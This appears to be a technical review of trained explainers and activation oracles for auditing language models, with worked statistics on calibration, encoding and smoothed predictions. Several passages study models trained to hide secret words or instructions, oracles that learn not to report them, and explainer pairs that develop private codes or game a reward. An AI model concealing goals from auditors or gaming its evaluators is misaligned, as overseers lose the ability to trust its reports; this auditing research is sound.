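| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, aligned projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Qwen beats the nearest-neighbour lookup on held-out features but does far worse than it on full activations and differences. A test on held-out features alone would have made Qwen look like a usable explainer for all three. Even the matching Llama explainer scores only 6.4 points higher than its untrained version on full activations.

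The larger Llama model needs a *projection*, a matrix that converts the target's vectors to the size of its own. It scored 12.6 on full activations when the projection started as a random matrix, and 33.8 when Li and colleagues first trained the projection to map the target's activations onto the larger model's activations for the same text. For an explainer, having internal representations similar to the target's therefore seems to matter more than being more capable.

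A matching explainer also needs fewer labels. Trained on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

Li and colleagues call the advantage of matching explainers *privileged access*. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a plainer explanation: a model already works in its own representation space, while a different model has to learn a translation. The improvement from aligning the 70B model's projection supports this explanation.

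Translation can't explain the results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which uses written explanations instead of activations. Models explained their own answers, and other models used those explanations to predict the first models' behavior on related inputs. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. Part of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own reasoning trace, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which have no such trace.

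A copy of the target is the better starting point under either explanation, so someone who only wants measurements that take little compute does not need to settle this debate. But fine-tuning changes the copy, and its statements may describe its own behaviour instead of the target's. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained explainers on the original model's behaviour and penalised drift away from it, but some drift remained. When the correct explanations for the original and trained models differed, the trained model's statements matched its own behaviour in 79% of cases on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments and 63% on refusals.

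If the aim is a model that explains itself, as Guo and colleagues present it, it is good that the trained model's statements describe its own behaviour. For a researcher measuring the original model, those statements are wrong wherever the trained model's behaviour has drifted from the original's. Without the penalty, the trained model drifted further, but its statements matched the original's behaviour better than its own. Comparing the two models' ordinary answers would show how many cases are at risk of this error.

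### Balanced tests and rare effects

Li and colleagues chose cases for the patching tests so that about half the patches change the answer. Otherwise most patches would leave it unchanged, and an explainer could score well by always predicting no change. But because changes are rarer in ordinary use, the scores don't show how reliable a predicted change would be there.

Suppose an explainer detects 80% of the patches that change the output (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 80% of those that don't (its *specificity*). In a balanced test, 80% of its predicted changes are real. Now suppose a researcher applies it to 1,000 patches, of which 5%, or 50, really change the output. It flags 40 of these. It also flags 20% of the other 950, which is 190 false alarms. The share of predicted changes that are real is

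$$\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.95}=\frac{40}{230}\approx17\%.$$

The explainer predicts that 23% of patches matter, but only 5% do. A map of important components based on these predictions would consist mostly of components that don't matter. For 80% of its predicted changes to be real at this base rate, the explainer would need a specificity of about 99%.

The same predictions can still narrow a search. Running exact patching on only the 230 flagged cases would find 40 of the 50 real effects, with less than a quarter of the forward passes needed to patch every case. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the ten missed effects matter and how well attribution patching would do with the same number of exact checks.

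### Activation oracles

Li and colleagues' explainers answer a few fixed types of question. An *activation oracle* is a language model that accepts any plain-language question along with activations from a target model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation. If *h* is the oracle's own hidden state at a placeholder and *v* is the target's activation, the oracle continues with

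$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so activations from any source have a suitable size. It also discards the original length of *v*, so the oracle can use only the direction of *v*.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the system prompt (the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation), some are yes-or-no questions from existing classification datasets, and most are questions about which words come just before or after the activations. The last kind needs no labelling because any text provides the answers. Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for the 70B model.

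These labels take little compute to produce because they come from texts and datasets instead of experiments on the target model. This also makes oracles different from the other predictors described so far. If someone asks an oracle what the target model is uncertain about, no procedure defines the correct answer, so there is no way to calculate an error rate.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on questions whose answers they or others had deliberately trained into the models. In the Taboo task, a model learns to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. When models followed a secret instruction, the oracle identified it in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. The oracles also matched the best internal method at identifying what kind of bad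 advice a model had learned to give. For models that had learned facts about invented people, accuracy was only about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when they have little information to base it on.

### Vague answers, invented answers and text inversion

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released Qwen3 oracles on ordinary reasoning. An automatic judge rated 49.4% of the answers as vague. An example is "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any mathematics problem. Other answers were specific but wrong. While the target model was working on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

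Correct answers can also mislead, because of what Jakkli and colleagues call *text inversion*. Most of the training examples teach the oracle to reconstruct nearby words. If the target has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle answers that the target is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered the phrase, which anyone could have read in the text.

One of their tests held the text constant. The target model received either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing, which left it visibly confused. Jakkli and colleagues then inserted the same neutral words into both runs and gave the oracle the activations at those words. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 pairs, and it never named the missing fact. This suggests that the oracle relied on the words, although a probe trained on the same activations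 would be needed to show that they encoded the difference.

They also edited a model's earlier reasoning so that the model hesitated for a new reason, but kept the words at the point of measurement the same. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

Even without text inversion, an oracle may be able to answer from what it learned in training instead of from the activations. An oracle fine-tuned from a Chinese model was asked whether that model was hiding information about politically sensitive events, and it answered at least as well without activations as with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of this work, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve.

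The oracles did detect some things that were not in the text. After Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle's output mentioned the sea and adventure while the model's text still looked normal. The added direction is similar to the planted behaviours on which oracles first did well.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) changed the training to address these problems. The most effective change was a new set of training questions. A language model splits a piece of the target's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle must answer it from activations in the first part. This and three smaller changes raised the score on the paper's benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.435 after adjustment for chance. The score for specific answers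 rose from 0.076 to only 0.205, so vagueness remains a serious problem.

Bauer and colleagues also found that the earlier oracles were better than their written answers suggested. On a test for flattery of the user, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No". But the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" separated cases with flattery from those without, with an AUROC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had found an AUROC of at most 0.60 on a similar task, but they used a different model and only 20 prompts.

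Bauer and colleagues also made two less encouraging observations. Oracles trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. In an early trial, a model that read the preceding text instead of the activations did about as well as an oracle. They do not consider that trial strong evidence, but this comparison matters most to anyone who can read the text.

### Blind spots from the oracle's own training

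Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will examine can make the oracle worse at detecting what the model hides. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the Taboo task with five secret words, then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations.

An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 94% of cases when the copies gave helpful hints and had been trained only on Taboo data. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. All the oracles did worse on copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

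The secret word's information still reaches the oracle, since a linear probe could identify the word from the oracle's hidden states well above chance, even when the oracle did not output it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 only, the probability of the correct word rose again. A likely cause is that the oracle learns to ignore the secret word during training, because the word leaves a trace in every activation the oracle trains on but is never part of a correct answer.

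The experiment covers one model and five words, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. It still gives a reason to train the oracle on a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared. If the behaviour emerges gradually in early training, there may be no such version.

### Five ways to attach a confidence

If oracles often guess, users need to know which answers to trust. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five measures of confidence on the Taboo task, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They tested each measure on 6,000 samples per oracle, combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the target and three ways of asking the oracle.

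- **Forced choice** gives the oracle the 20 possible words and compares the probabilities it assigns to them.
- **Agreement** samples 20 answers and uses the share of the most common one.
- **Answer probability** is the probability of the word the oracle writes.
- **Label scoring** asks how confident the oracle is and reads the probability it assigns to "very high", out of five labels.
- **Stated confidence** asks the oracle to write a number from 0 to 100.

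The table gives the range over the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the share of answers that are correct, so 0 is perfect. AUROC here compares correct answers with wrong ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement (temperature 1) | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
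| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated confidence | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence number an oracle writes is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. The probabilities of the five labels are informative, so the oracle represents its uncertainty internally but does not express it in the number it writes.

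Forced choice is more accurate than free answers partly because it limits the answer to a list of words, but it also reveals knowledge that free answers don't show. Most wrong free answers were words such as "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the real word. In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice found the right word.

When an auditor is looking for an unknown hidden goal and has no list of candidates, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement between sampled answers. Five secret words with known answers are enough to tune the sampling temperature. Bauer and colleagues also used agreement to filter answers on the Taboo task. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded four fifths of the cases.

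Neither result guarantees good calibration on other questions, since the 6,000 samples involve only 20 words and a single task. Checking for agreement also can't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time. When Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles failed to report the secret word, they often remained confident in a wrong one.

### Testing the answers by experiment

Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, argues for trained explainers despite such problems. The idea is to train an assistant on a task, such as predicting the results of interventions, that a system can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internal structure. Unlike manual analysis, this training can use ever more data and compute. People then need a way to extract what the assistant has learned, ideally as claims they can test.

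Recent experiments support part of this case. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent find odd behaviour in language models and edit the prompts to discover what caused it. They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Their predictions improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on questions with hints, which were not part of the training.

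The same work found that existing tools for describing activations did not help a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effect of each edit from the transcript. This was true of an activation oracle and two other tools, for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever included a statement that one caused the other. One tool's descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

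Li and colleagues regard their explainers as a complement to experiments and advise users to validate the explainers' statements with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Users can check a predicted patching effect by running the patch. To check an oracle's free-form answer, they first have to turn it into a prediction about behaviour.

For example, in one investigation by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that returns a random number. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake. The model misread the function in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only one of 30 with "a" and "b".

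## When the explainer and its evaluator are trained together

Renaming a function's parameters and running Gemma again is a fair test of an explanation because training the explainer cannot change how Gemma responds. Some methods instead train the explainer together with a second network that scores its explanations. The two networks can then develop a private code that gets high scores without explaining anything.

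*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest demonstration, using two popular methods, L2X and INVASE. In both, a *selector* network receives the whole input and picks a few features to reveal to a *predictor* network, which predicts the answer from those features alone. The revealed features are the explanation, and a trained selector produces them for a new input in a single pass. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while revealing one pixel per image. The value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from which pixel the selector picked.

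### A two-class code worked by hand

For an input *x* with the answer *y*, let *S* be the set of revealed features and *q* the predictor's probability. Both networks train to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(y\mid S,x_S)-\lambda\,|S|\bigr],$$

where *λ* is the penalty for each revealed feature. INVASE uses this form, while L2X fixes the number of features in advance. The predictor can tell which features are missing, so it receives the set *S* as well as the values in it.

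Suppose every film review reads "the film was", then "so" or "not", then "good" or "bad", and all four versions are equally common. "So good" and "not bad" are positive, and the other two are negative. Neither of the last two words predicts the sentiment by itself, so an honest explanation has to reveal both, which incurs a penalty of 2*λ*.

But the selector receives the whole review and can work out whether it is positive or negative. If it reveals "the" in positive reviews and "film" in negative ones, the predictor learns that "the" means positive and "film" means negative, so it is always right, for a penalty of *λ* per review. If the selector reveals nothing in negative reviews, the average penalty falls to *λ*/2.

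| Revealed words | Average words | Log-probability, predictor trained jointly | Log-probability, predictor trained on random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last two words | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "The" if positive, "film" if negative | 1 | 0 | −0.69 |
| "The" if positive, nothing if negative | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |

Joint training favours the code over the honest explanation at any positive *λ*. A predictor trained on randomly chosen words assigns each answer a probability of 0.5 when given "the", because the word occurs in every review. With that predictor, the honest explanation scores best when *λ* is below about 0.35.

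### What joint training leaves out

Jethani and colleagues prove that this is a general property of the objective. Their first lemma is that the best joint solution never reveals more than one feature if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with every added feature. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the position of one pixel can signal 784 different messages, and ten are enough to identify the digit. When the input leaves the class uncertain, the selection can also signal the degree of uncertainty. There are 307,721 sets of at most two pixels, and each could stand for a different list of class probabilities.

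The second lemma concerns features that only determine which rule applies. In patients with chest pain, for example, a blood test for troponin shows whether the heart is injured. If it is, heart imaging may best predict the risk of death, and otherwise a chest X-ray may. A selector can reveal the heart image for some patients and the X-ray for others without revealing troponin, because the predictor can infer the test result from which image it receives. The lemma requires that each rule use a different set of features and, again, that the penalty rise with each feature selected. The best joint solution then omits every feature that serves only to choose between rules.

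Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, illustrate this with three coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*. The answer matches *a* 90% of the time if *c* is 1, and matches *b* 90% of the time if *c* is 0. A selector that reveals only *a* in the first case and only *b* in the second lets a jointly trained predictor reach 90% accuracy, the highest possible even with all three coins visible. Anyone reading the explanations would conclude that *c* is irrelevant, although it determines which coin the answer tends to match.

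### Evaluating on random masks

Replacing the predictor with a new one trained on the revealed features does not detect the code, because the code is also in the new training data. In the film reviews, "the" still appears only with positive answers, so the new predictor learns the same code. ROAR, an established test, retrains a model on masked inputs because a model trained on complete inputs gives unreliable outputs when most features are missing. But retraining on the selector's masks also lets the evaluator learn from the masks.

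Retraining on the features left after removing the selected ones doesn't help in the coin example. If *c* is 1 and *a* is removed, *b* and *c* contain no information about the answer, so the selection gets the best possible score even though it never reveals *c*.

Jethani and colleagues' alternative, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on masks that hide each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. These masks contain no information about the answer, so the evaluator has to learn from the values of the visible features. With perfect training, it would give the true probability of each answer given any subset of visible features. L2X's accuracy on digits falls from 96.0% to 11.4% under EVAL-X, which is about the accuracy of always guessing the most common digit.

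They then built REAL-X, an explainer whose predictor trains on random masks while the selector learns which features help that predictor. The selector's choices never enter the predictor's training data, so the predictor cannot learn a code from them. For comparison, BASE-X uses the same optimisation method but trains the two networks jointly.

| Method | Deciding feature selected, synthetic data | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | Radiologists' average rank |
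|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 25–35% | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 38–47% | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 24–62% | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |

The three synthetic datasets have eleven random numbers per case, and the sign of the last one determines which of two formulas generates the answer. REAL-X always selected that last number. The joint methods sometimes did too, because training does not always reach the optimum that the lemma describes. Irrelevant features made up as much as 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with at most 3.1% of INVASE's.

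The radiologists' ranks come from chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart. On these X-rays, L2X's accuracy dropped from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the revealed regions were enough for a diagnosis, and they nearly always put REAL-X first. This shows that REAL-X's selections are useful to a doctor, though a network may rely on different regions than a doctor would.

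The EVAL-X scores probably exaggerate REAL-X's advantage. REAL-X's own predictor is trained in the same way as EVAL-X, so its selector has in effect been optimized against a copy of the evaluator. EVAL-X may also be inaccurate when few pixels are visible, because its training masks show about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never only a few. INVASE revealed much the same pixels for every digit, so its choice of pixels could encode little about the digit, yet its accuracy still fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

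On the synthetic data, a better check used 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of the eleven features. REAL-X remained the best of the four methods on all three datasets, and EVAL-X's scores were close to those of the separate models.

### Encoding with an independent evaluator

Puli and colleagues show that independent training does not prevent every kind of encoding. By their definition, an explanation encodes if the fact that the selector chose certain features says more about the answer than the values of those features do:

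$$P(y\mid x_S,\ S\text{ selected})\neq P(y\mid x_S).$$

In the coin example, the answer matches *a* 90% of the time when the selector reveals *a*, but only 70% of the time overall. The difference comes from *c*, which the explanation hides.

Puli and colleagues prove that the selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but that selection may need more features than the user allows. The table gives the scores for the coins. Its third column measures encoding as the mutual information between the answer and the fact that those features were selected, given their revealed values. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a multiple of this amount from the EVAL-X score, and they set the multiple to 20.

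| Revealed coins | EVAL-X | Encoding | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, plus *a* or *b* as *c* dictates | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only *a* or *b*, as *c* dictates | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always *a* | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |

With a limit of one coin, EVAL-X scores the encoding selection higher than the non-encoding one that always reveals *a*. The evaluator never learned a code, but the selector reveals *a* only when *a* matters, and the evaluator's predictions are correct more often in those cases.

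REAL-X behaved this way when Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, following the encoding pattern for at least 80% of inputs on simulated data of this type. In another test, the colour of one part of an image decided which of two animal pictures supplied the label. In every image, REAL-X selected the picture that supplied the label and left out the colour. A tight limit on explanation length can therefore bring back the omission that REAL-X avoided on the earlier synthetic data, so it is worth checking whether allowing a few more features changes the selection. STRIPE-X would detect the problem, but it relies on further trained networks, and errors in these can make a non-encoding explanation look like an encoding one.

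Encoding can occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They also told the model to list every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film.

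### Filling in the missing features

An evaluator also needs values to replace the hidden features, and choosing them is a problem here just as it is in ablation. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explainability as statistical inference* that the usual choice, a constant, distorts which features are selected even when the evaluator is trained independently. With a constant, the ideal evaluator can change abruptly as features are hidden, and neural networks fit abrupt changes badly. If the evaluator is inaccurate for some subsets of features, the explainer learns to avoid or favour features because of those errors.

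Jethani and colleagues recommended replacing hidden features with a constant that real features never take, so that the network can recognise which features are hidden. But their experiments used zero, which in digit images is also the value of a black background pixel. Senetaire and colleagues tried constants from −10 to 9 on one of the synthetic datasets, where most values lie near zero. Selections were much worse with constants outside the range from −1 to 1, so the recommended kind of constant performed worst.

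They propose *multiple imputation*, which draws several plausible values for the hidden features, given the visible ones, and averages the predictions:

$$p(y\mid x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p(\cdot\mid x_S)}\bigl[p(y\mid \tilde x)\bigr].$$

The predictor then always receives a complete input, which makes it harder to tell which features the selector revealed.

One test of this placed a handwritten digit and a picture of clothing side by side in random order, with the digit as the label. Any pixel selected from the clothing picture is therefore an error. When the selector revealed about 10% of pixels, filling in the rest by multiple imputation led to fewer of these errors than filling them in with constants, including when the predictor was trained as in REAL-X. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, all the approaches did about equally well. The benefit depends on how realistic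 the imputed values are, and the synthetic data are a favourable case because their true distribution is known.

### Codes in text

Selectors that pick phrases from a text can also develop codes. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a selector that chose only a full stop from a positive beer review. They also trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review without regard to the answer. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, but a predictor trained on full reviews classified only about 58% of the same snippets correctly.

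Liu and colleagues conclude that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns. Much of this may be ordinary memorisation, since its accuracy was far lower on new reviews, and the full-text predictor had not been trained on snippets. In their other, more informative test, an *attacker* network picks text from each review to make the predictor give the opposite answer. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick one from a negative review. These attacks succeeded very often against standard joint training. Some of these successes could occur without a fault in the predictor, because a negative review may contain real praise.

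Training the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative reduced the attack success rate to around 50%. The selected words also matched human annotations better, with the F1 score rising by up to 9 points.

Researchers have since used joint training to study the internals of language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They point out that this objective does not require the description to be readable or related to the activation's content. Training both models on text summaries first and then penalising drift kept the descriptions readable. The descriptions usually fit the text's general theme but can contain invented details, such as a king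 who does not appear in the text.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for codes in small autoencoders of this type, using template texts in which every fact was known. All five runs with standard training produced codes, in the form of false statements that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on those descriptions. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True statements still affected the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

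Dingeto tested a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses many real effects. Still, the reconstruction score seems to depend mostly on the general topic, so a high score is weak evidence for any particular claim.

### Measurements the predictor could not influence

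Researchers should score a predictor against measurements it could not influence. AT2 and the Shapley predictors, including FastSHAP, have an advantage because their training targets come from a fixed model. Their predictions can still contain false patterns, but training cannot produce a code shared by the predictor and the reference.

Freezing an evaluator after joint training does not make it independent, since it may have learned the code. Training against an independent score can also make that score unreliable as a test. Dingeto rewarded the describing model for sentences that affected the reconstruction, and the reward rose, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The model had merged and rearranged sentences in ways that changed how the reward counted them. At least one evaluator, or a set of exact measurements, should therefore not be used for training or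 for choosing between versions of the predictor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked several of their descriptions in this way. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies remained in the original language. Other descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the edit into a change in the activation, and ran the model again. The rhyme changed about half the time. The reconstructor supplied the change in the activation, but the target model, which was not part of the autoencoder's training, produced the new rhyme.

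## How accurate-looking predictions create false patterns

Even a predictor trained on measurements of a fixed model can produce patterns that the measurements lack, because training with squared error removes from its predictions any variation in the measurements that the inputs don't determine.

Suppose a predictor receives identical inputs for three prompts, and patching a certain attention head changes the target model's score by 0, 0 and 9. The predictor must output one number *g* for all three, so its average squared error is

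$$\tfrac13\bigl[2g^2+(9-g)^2\bigr].$$

This error is smallest when *g* is 3, the average of the three effects. It is then 18, compared with 27 for a prediction of 0. The best prediction is therefore an effect that none of the prompts has. With absolute error, another common choice, the best prediction would be the median, which is 0 here and misses the large effect.

The same holds for any set of cases with identical inputs. If *m* is the best prediction from the inputs *x*, the variance of the reference values *a* splits into two parts:

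$$\operatorname{Var}(a)=\operatorname{Var}(m)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid x)\bigr].$$

The last term is the error that no predictor with these inputs can avoid, so the predictions vary less than the reference values by exactly that amount.

### Two components and one visible cause

Suppose two attention heads have patching effects

$$a_1=x+z_1,\qquad a_2=x+z_2.$$

Here *x* is something the predictor can compute from its inputs, such as standardized prompt length, while *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the parts of each head's effect that cannot be predicted from the inputs. All three are independent standard normal variables. The best prediction for both heads is *x*, which has a correlation of 0.71 with each head's actual effect.

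| | Actual effects | Predicted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between the two heads | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correlation of each effect with *x* | 0.71 | 1 |
| Effects above 3 | 1.7% | 0.135% |
| Cases in which the two effects differ by more than 2 | 16% | 0% |

The correlation doubles because the two heads share the same covariance in both columns, which is the variance of *x*, while the variance by which it is divided falls from 2 to 1. More generally, let *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> be the correlations between the best predictions and the actual effects. If the hidden parts of the two effects are unrelated, then

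$$\operatorname{corr}(m_1,m_2)=\frac{\operatorname{corr}(a_1,a_2)}{r_1r_2}.$$

The correlation between an effect and one of the predictor's inputs also rises, but only by a factor of 1/*r*.

A better predictor distorts less. The next table shows what happens if the predictor also receives part of *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>.

| Correlation with the actual effects | Correlation between the heads (actual: 0.5) | Predicted effects above 3 (actual: 1.7%) |
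|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.135% |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.40% |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.92% |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.28% |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 1.61% |

Even at a correlation of 0.90, which would please most researchers, the predictor misses almost half of the large effects and overstates the relationship between the heads by nearly a quarter.

### Clusters, rare components and shared mechanisms

Researchers often group components whose effects rise and fall together. Suppose a model has 100 heads, and 50 behave exactly like the first head in the example while the other 50 behave exactly like the second. The actual effects form two groups, with a correlation of 1 within each group and 0.5 between them. The predicted effects form a single group because the two groups differ only in *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>.

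Prediction can also create false groups. Suppose *x* is the type of question, coded as −1 for yes-or-no questions and +1 for open ones. All the predictions then equal either −1 or +1, which looks like two sharply separated kinds of behaviour, but the actual effects spread so widely around these values that they form a single hump.

A fixed cut-off does the most harm in searches for rare components. Among 10,000 cases, about 170 have an effect above 3, but the predictor puts only about 14 above 3, and about 8 of those actually exceed it. Ranking the cases by predicted effect works better. The top 170 include about 52 of the cases with effects above 3, and taking exact measurements of the top fifth would find about nine in ten of all such cases. The predictions are therefore useful for deciding what to measure first, but the number of predictions above 3 is a poor guide to how common large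 effects are.

Half of the variance in each head's effect is unrelated to the other head, but the predicted correlation of 1 would also suggest that the two heads belong to one mechanism. The predicted correlation is perfect because the predictor uses the same input for both heads. AT2 scores carry a similar risk. They are weighted sums of attention weights, so a strong relationship between the scores and attention is partly built in and is not evidence that attention drives the actual effects.

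The error can go the other way when the shared cause is hidden from the predictor. If the effects were *x*<sub>1</sub> + *z* and *x*<sub>2</sub> + *z*, with a separate visible cause for each head and *z* hidden, the actual correlation would again be 0.5, but the predicted one would be 0. A researcher would then miss a real shared mechanism. Lowering predicted correlations is therefore not enough to correct them, and the correction requires exact measurements of both heads on the same cases.

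### The highest scores include the largest errors

A perfectly trained predictor is right on average, even about the cases it ranks highest. Among cases where it predicts an effect of 3, the actual effects average 3. A predictor trained on limited data makes additional errors, and choosing its highest scores tends to select cases whose effects it overestimates.

Suppose the prediction is *p* = *x* + *e*, where *e* is an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The average actual effect among cases with prediction *p* is

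$$\mathbb{E}[a\mid p]=\frac{p}{1+0.25}=0.8\,p.$$

Heads with a predicted effect of 4 have an actual effect of 3.2 on average, even though the prediction errors average zero over all cases.

Selecting the largest predictions is more misleading when some cases are harder to predict than others. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 on 95% of cases and 2 on the other 5%, which are unlike anything in the training data. The unfamiliar 5% then account for about 70% of all predictions above 3, and their actual effects average a fifth of the predicted ones. Someone who looks through the top of the list for surprising components will mostly find cases the predictor predicts poorly.

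Errors can even make the predictions look more realistic. If *e* had a variance of 1, the predictions would have a variance of 2 and exceed 3 in 1.7% of cases, as the actual effects do. But their correlation with the actual effects would fall from 0.71 to 0.5. A realistic spread of predictions is therefore not evidence that individual predictions are right.

### Blurred storms in AI weather forecasts

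This smoothing is best documented in weather forecasting, where forecasters can later compare every prediction with what happened. AI weather models learn from decades of reconstructed past weather, and most early ones were trained to minimize squared or absolute error. They take far less computation than physics-based simulations and often have lower average errors.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how much a forecast should shrink. If the weather has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has a standard deviation of *σ* and a correlation of *ρ* with the weather, the expected squared error is

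$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho.$$

The error is smallest when the spread of the predictions, *σ*, equals their correlation with the actual effects, *ρ*. The two heads fit this rule, since the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.71 times that of the actual effects. Predictions shrink because of what is known as the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized once for missing the real storm and again for predicting one where there was none, while a forecast with no storm is penalized only once. Small features are the hardest to place, so they shrink most. Subich and colleagues followed a version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, through its training. The strength of its forecast temperature features about 400 km across closely tracked their correlation with the real ones.

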